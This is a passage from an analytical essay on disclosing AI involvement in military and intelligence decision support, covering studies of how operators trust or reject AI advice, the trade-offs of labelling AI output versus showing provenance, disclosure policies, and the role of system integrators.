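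Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets rejected correct AI advice in 44% of rounds, which would make distrust of algorithms a far bigger problem than automation bias. This figure is doubtful because the analysis seems to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet. A cadet who kept a correct answer that the AI had just confirmed would then count as having rejected its advice. Kahn and colleagues say they analyzed only advice that contradicted the participant's first answer, which should have removed about half the rounds. But 236 cadets with five easy rounds each, and an AI adviser in 44% of them, would produce about 519 AI-advised rounds before any were removed, and the analysis contains 516.

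*Black Box Warfare* (2026) provides better evidence that soldiers distrust algorithms. The researchers built a close replica of an AI system used in military targeting and tested it in two experiments on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of aversion to the algorithm, especially when a strike would cause a lot of collateral damage. Adding features that explained the algorithm's recommendations reduced the aversion and led participants to evaluate the recommendations more thoughtfully. According to a reader's comment under Schneier's post, both experiments compared AI with human analysts, and the explanation consisted of three pieces of source data.

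This is hard to reconcile with the testimony that Israeli soldiers approved Lavender's predictions with little checking. Another of Schneier's readers wondered whether participants had behaved differently because they knew they were in a study. The participants also had no queue of targets and no commander waiting for an answer. Kahn and colleagues argue that Israel's use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept. If so, a soldier's private doubts would have made little difference, because someone can distrust an algorithm and still approve its output when the rules require it.

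### What senior officers say would earn their trust

In *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) studied which facts about a military AI system affect officers' trust in it. In October 2023 he surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals. Each officer read nine descriptions of an AI-enabled technology in a large war. The descriptions varied at random in nine respects, including the technology's precision, how much control people kept, and how many civilians died. Officers rated their trust on a five-point scale, which he rescaled to run from 0 to 1. This method, a conjoint experiment, estimates how much each detail changes the average rating.

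| Change in the description | Effect on trust (scale of 0 to 1) |
|---|---|
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 |
| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of fewest | −0.31 |

Every description involved AI, so the experiment cannot show what happens when officers learn that AI is present. It does suggest that they would then want to know the system's measured precision and whether a person had checked the result, which a display could show, and how many civilians the system will kill, which an operator cannot see in advance. One officer wanted at least 95% accuracy from a strike system with no human to hold accountable.

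Lushenko presents the results as evidence about strategic decisions, but the scenario described army forces adopting a new technology during a war, not advisers deciding whether to start one. The ratings also measure only stated trust, and officers who rated a system at 0.7 might rely on it more or less under pressure than their rating suggests.

### When disclosure makes decisions worse

A label that makes people more cautious will lead them to reject some good advice along with the bad. Suppose an AI system contradicts an operator's first answer in 1,000 yes-or-no decisions, and the AI is right in 800 of them. Without a label, the operator follows the AI 90% of the time, whether it is right or wrong, and makes 740 correct decisions. If a label lowers that rate to 70%, the operator avoids 40 mistakes but makes 160 new ones, so the total falls to 620.

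In general, if the AI is right in a share *p* of the disagreements, the share of correct decisions is

*p* × *R* + (1 − *p*) × (1 − *W*),

where *R* is the share of right advice that the operator follows and *W* is the share of wrong advice. A label improves accuracy only if

(1 − *p*) × (fall in *W*) > *p* × (fall in *R*).

When *p* is 0.8, relying less on the advice helps only if operators' use of wrong advice falls more than four times as much as their use of right advice. When *p* is below one half, it helps even if both fall equally.

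*p* is usually lower than the system's advertised accuracy because it covers only the cases where the system and the operator disagree. If a model is right 95% of the time, an operator is right 90% of the time, and their errors are independent, the model is right in about 68% of their disagreements. The label then has to reduce reliance on wrong advice only about twice as much as on right advice.

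The seriousness of the mistakes also matters. If the 40 mistakes were strikes on the wrong building and the 160 were delays of an hour, most commanders would accept the delays to avoid the strikes. But a unit can make that choice sensibly only if it has measured both numbers. The experiments also suggest that the word "AI" does little to help people tell right advice from wrong. Explanations sometimes help, as they did in the trials where people judged an agent's plans for defending a base.

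The aircraft-identification experiments always told participants whether their advice came from AI or from a person. Embedded AI's output usually appears as a track, a sentence or a database row, with no adviser named. No experiment described here compared labelled items with unlabelled ones, so the effect of disclosure on ordinary system data must still largely be inferred.

### What British officials wanted to be told

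The British government commissioned *AI and Strategic Decision-Making*, a study of how to tell ministers and senior officials about AI in the intelligence they receive. Hughes, Carter and colleagues (2024) wrote it at the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI. Its sponsors were GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, and the Joint Intelligence Organisation, which prepares assessments for national leaders, according to the government announcement *AI will be key to future national security decision making*.

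Hughes and colleagues use the term "AI-enriched intelligence" for assessments that draw on AI at some stage. According to a summary of their findings by techUK (2024), a technology trade association, decision-makers varied greatly in technical knowledge and were more willing to trust such intelligence when interpretable sources that did not depend on AI supported it. Participants repeatedly said that decision-makers would need a basic understanding of AI, its current capabilities and how agencies test it before they could base an important decision on it.

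Wanting corroboration is reasonable, but it requires someone to know which sources are free of AI. If a report does not mention that a model translated an intercept, an official may take the intercept as independent support for another AI finding. Readers of the Israeli intelligence reports that treated every source alike would have been unable to check AI findings against sources free of AI.

Hughes and colleagues recommended that the Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for British analysts, write guidance on expressing uncertainty in AI-enriched intelligence, with standard wording for its limitations. They also wanted guidance on when analysts should mention AI at all. They proposed keeping the main assessment readable for people without technical training and making further details of a system's performance available to those who asked.

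British analysts use standard terms for probability, in which "likely" means roughly 55% to 75%. An analyst could include the risk of a bad translation in that figure without mentioning AI. The official reading the report would get a fair estimate but no idea how to improve it. If the main doubt is about one translated word, a linguist may be able to resolve it in ten minutes, but a linguist cannot help if the doubt is about whether the speaker was telling the truth. With a separate note about the translation, the official would know which kind of doubt remains.

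According to the government announcement, Hughes and colleagues also believed that failing to use AI would be a missed opportunity and could make intelligence assessments less valuable. So they were trying to make AI usable for senior decision-makers, and their recommendations are less strict than a rule requiring analysts to disclose every use.

### Inventories and their gaps

Existing rules mostly require disclosure to people other than the operator, such as the auditors and members of the public who can read an agency's inventory of its AI. American civilian agencies have had to list their uses of AI since a presidential order of 2020, and a White House memorandum of April 2025 kept this as a yearly requirement. The memorandum exempts the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies from listing individual uses, and it does not cover national security systems. A Biden administration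 framework of October 2024 required defence and intelligence agencies to keep yearly lists of their high-impact uses, but they do not have to publish these lists, so outsiders cannot check how complete they are.

Audits give some reason to doubt that agencies' records of their AI use are complete. In 2022 the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon's first inventory of its AI work left out classified activities. The following year it examined the AI inventories of 20 civilian agencies, which had fewer secrets to protect, and found that only five had given complete information about every use. Such gaps would make it harder to reconstruct an incident like the 2024 strikes in Iraq, where the Pentagon could not say whether AI had played a part.

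Even a complete inventory would be little help to an analyst at a screen. It might list a translation model that her agency uses, which she probably knows about, but not whether that model produced the sentence she is reading.

### Sourcing standards and traceability

Two directives from 2015 set sourcing standards for finished American intelligence reports, but not for live maps or radios. Intelligence Community Directive 206 requires analysts to cite their sources, and Directive 203 requires them to describe the quality of those sources and of the data and methods behind a judgement. An analyst who cites an intercepted call has complied with Directive 206 whether a linguist or a program translated it, because the source is still the call. Directive 203 could cover the translation, if the analyst knows a program did it and regards that as part of the method.

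One of the five AI principles the Pentagon adopted in 2020 is that its systems should be "traceable", meaning that the relevant personnel should understand the technology and that its methods, data sources and design should be open to audit. The principles NATO members agreed in 2021 include "explainability and traceability" in a similar sense. Well-kept documentation could satisfy both principles even if no operator ever read it. Tracing a particular symbol on a particular occasion requires a log of what each component did to it.

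The *Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*, which nearly 60 countries had endorsed by October 2024, deals more directly with users. Kahn and colleagues quote its provision that states should train personnel who use military AI, or approve its use, to understand its limits and avoid automation bias. This works for people who know they are using AI or approving its use, but a commander who reads a machine-translated intercept may not think of himself as an AI user, and the office that decides who gets the training may not see him as one either.

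A component list would record each AI model in a product, its version and perhaps its training data. It extends the software bill of materials, which lists a program's code libraries so that security staff can quickly find a flawed one. Buyers could use the component list to see whether two apparently independent tools rely on the same translation model and might therefore make the same mistakes. Suppliers have reason to resist, since a detailed list may reveal trade secrets to competitors and weak points to an enemy.

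The standing of these measures in late 2026 appears to be as follows:

| Measure | Standing | Who learns about the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Public AI inventories | Required of civilian agencies, with exemptions for defence and intelligence | The public and auditors |
| US intelligence sourcing directives | Binding on intelligence agencies | Readers of finished reports, if the analyst mentions it |
| Pentagon traceability principle | Department policy, unevenly followed | Mainly engineers and testers |
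| NATO traceability principle | Agreed by members, with no penalty for ignoring it | Mainly engineers and testers |
| Political Declaration | Voluntary | People whom a state chooses to train |
| Lists of models in a product | Required only where a contract says so | Buyers and maintainers |

None of the six requires a mark on an operator's display.

### The case against labelling everything

If such a mark were required on everything a model has touched, it would soon mean very little, because models now touch so much. Suppose a map shows 1,000 items, a model has processed 950 of them, and ten of those 950 are wrong. An officer has time to check 20 items. If she picks them at random from the whole map, she will find 0.20 errors on average. If she picks them from the items labelled "AI", she will find 0.21. But if the system instead marks 60 items as doubtful, and six of the ten errors are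 among them, she will find two on average by checking 20 of those. That is about ten times as many errors as she would find using the "AI" label, and 940 symbols are left unmarked.

People would also learn to ignore such a label, as they do frequent false alarms, because it would give them no reason to act, even though it would always be correct.

A rule would also have to define what counts as AI. The software that predicts a track's next position uses a formula that engineers wrote, but they may have set one of its values with machine learning. A model may have suggested a sorting rule that an officer then approved. Gallup counted weather apps as AI, but half its respondents apparently did not. Two contractors acting in good faith could read the same rule and label similar products differently. Operators might also assume the unlabelled product is safer, although old hand-written rules,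 like those that misclassified a Tornado in 2003, can be as wrong as a model.

A provenance label avoids the argument over how to define AI. It shows where an item came from and what has happened to it since, for example "intercepted call, machine translation, not checked by a linguist" or "satellite image from 2019, no later comparison". An operator can respond to these labels by finding a linguist or requesting a new image, whereas the word "AI" does not suggest any particular check.

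*Integrators at war* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2026) recounts how senior American officials accidentally included a journalist in a 2025 group chat about an imminent attack on Yemen. The chat was on Signal, a commercial messaging app, and one official's iPhone had stored a wrong number for a contact after an automatic suggestion. Whether or not that feature counts as AI, a label marking the number as an unconfirmed suggestion from the phone might have prompted the official to check it.

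Showing provenance also has drawbacks. A full history of every item would fill the screen with text, so most of it would have to stay hidden until an operator asked for it. Some sources are too secret to name to everyone who sees the map, though the display could often show "one source, unconfirmed" without revealing more. Confidence figures are useful only if somebody has tested them. If a model is right about only 70% of the items it scores at 95%, showing the figure will do more harm than leaving it out.

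The record also has to be kept through each transfer, which did not happen in the Israeli reports. A rule could require each summary to include the least certain step in an item's history. Such a rule would be short enough to follow in a busy headquarters and easier to audit than a general duty to be transparent.

Disclosure of either kind addresses only how people respond to an individual recommendation. Carnegie Endowment (2026) distinguishes this from the way decision-support systems let forces find and attack more lawful targets, and do so faster. An officer with 72 seconds per target would have little time to read even perfect provenance information.

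### The people who connect the models

Integrators usually decide what the screen shows about each item. Müller and colleagues use this term for the people between a model's developers and its users, who fit an AI system into existing computers, procedures and chains of command. They may be project managers, systems engineers, interface designers or lawyers. Müller and colleagues write about decisions to go to war, but a maritime map or an intercept database needs the same kind of work.

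Integrators may be the only people who know where all the models are. Müller and colleagues do not make this claim, but it plausibly follows from how the work is divided. A developer knows how a translation model behaves but may not know that its output ends up in a targeting file, and an officer sees the file but not the model. The integrator connected the model to the file, and can say that the model fills a particular field on the screen when the audio is in Arabic and that a linguist fills it when the audio is in another language.

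A component list can show that a product contains a translation model, but not which fields the model fills. To find that out, a unit needs a map of how data moves through the system, and the integrator is the natural choice to draw it. The map must be kept up to date, because an update can replace a written rule with a model without changing anything the operator sees.

*Integrators at War* (Müller, Chiodo and Sienknecht, 2025), an earlier version of the paper, explains why this work is easily neglected. When integrators do it well, nobody notices them. When something goes wrong, people tend to blame a design fault or a user's error and overlook the connection between the two. Many integrators are temporary contractors, and the generals or politicians who use the system can overrule them or end their contracts. An integrator who thinks a display hides too much may decide it is safer to keep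 quiet.

Senior users may also ask for a display that hides uncertainty. Müller and colleagues cite 2003 trials of planning software with the US military, in which users kept asking for one simple way to enter information and avoided the tool's richer method. The integrator has to satisfy such users without removing the detail that would have warned them. With only a handful of senior users, there is little chance to test which of two designs leads to better decisions.

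Müller and colleagues recommend compulsory training for integrators, minimum standards for their work, thorough documentation, and regular discussions with users that continue after the system enters service. They give ten headings for this, from the first planning talks to emergency procedures. The list is sensible but broad, and they offer no evidence yet that following it helps users understand a display better.

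A unit could test whether operators know where their information comes from by picking twenty items from a working display, asking the operators for the source of each, and comparing their answers with the integrator's map of sources. Where the operators are wrong, the unit can change the display or the training. If the integrator cannot identify the sources either, the unit has a more basic problem, and it is better to discover that before the integrator's contract ends.
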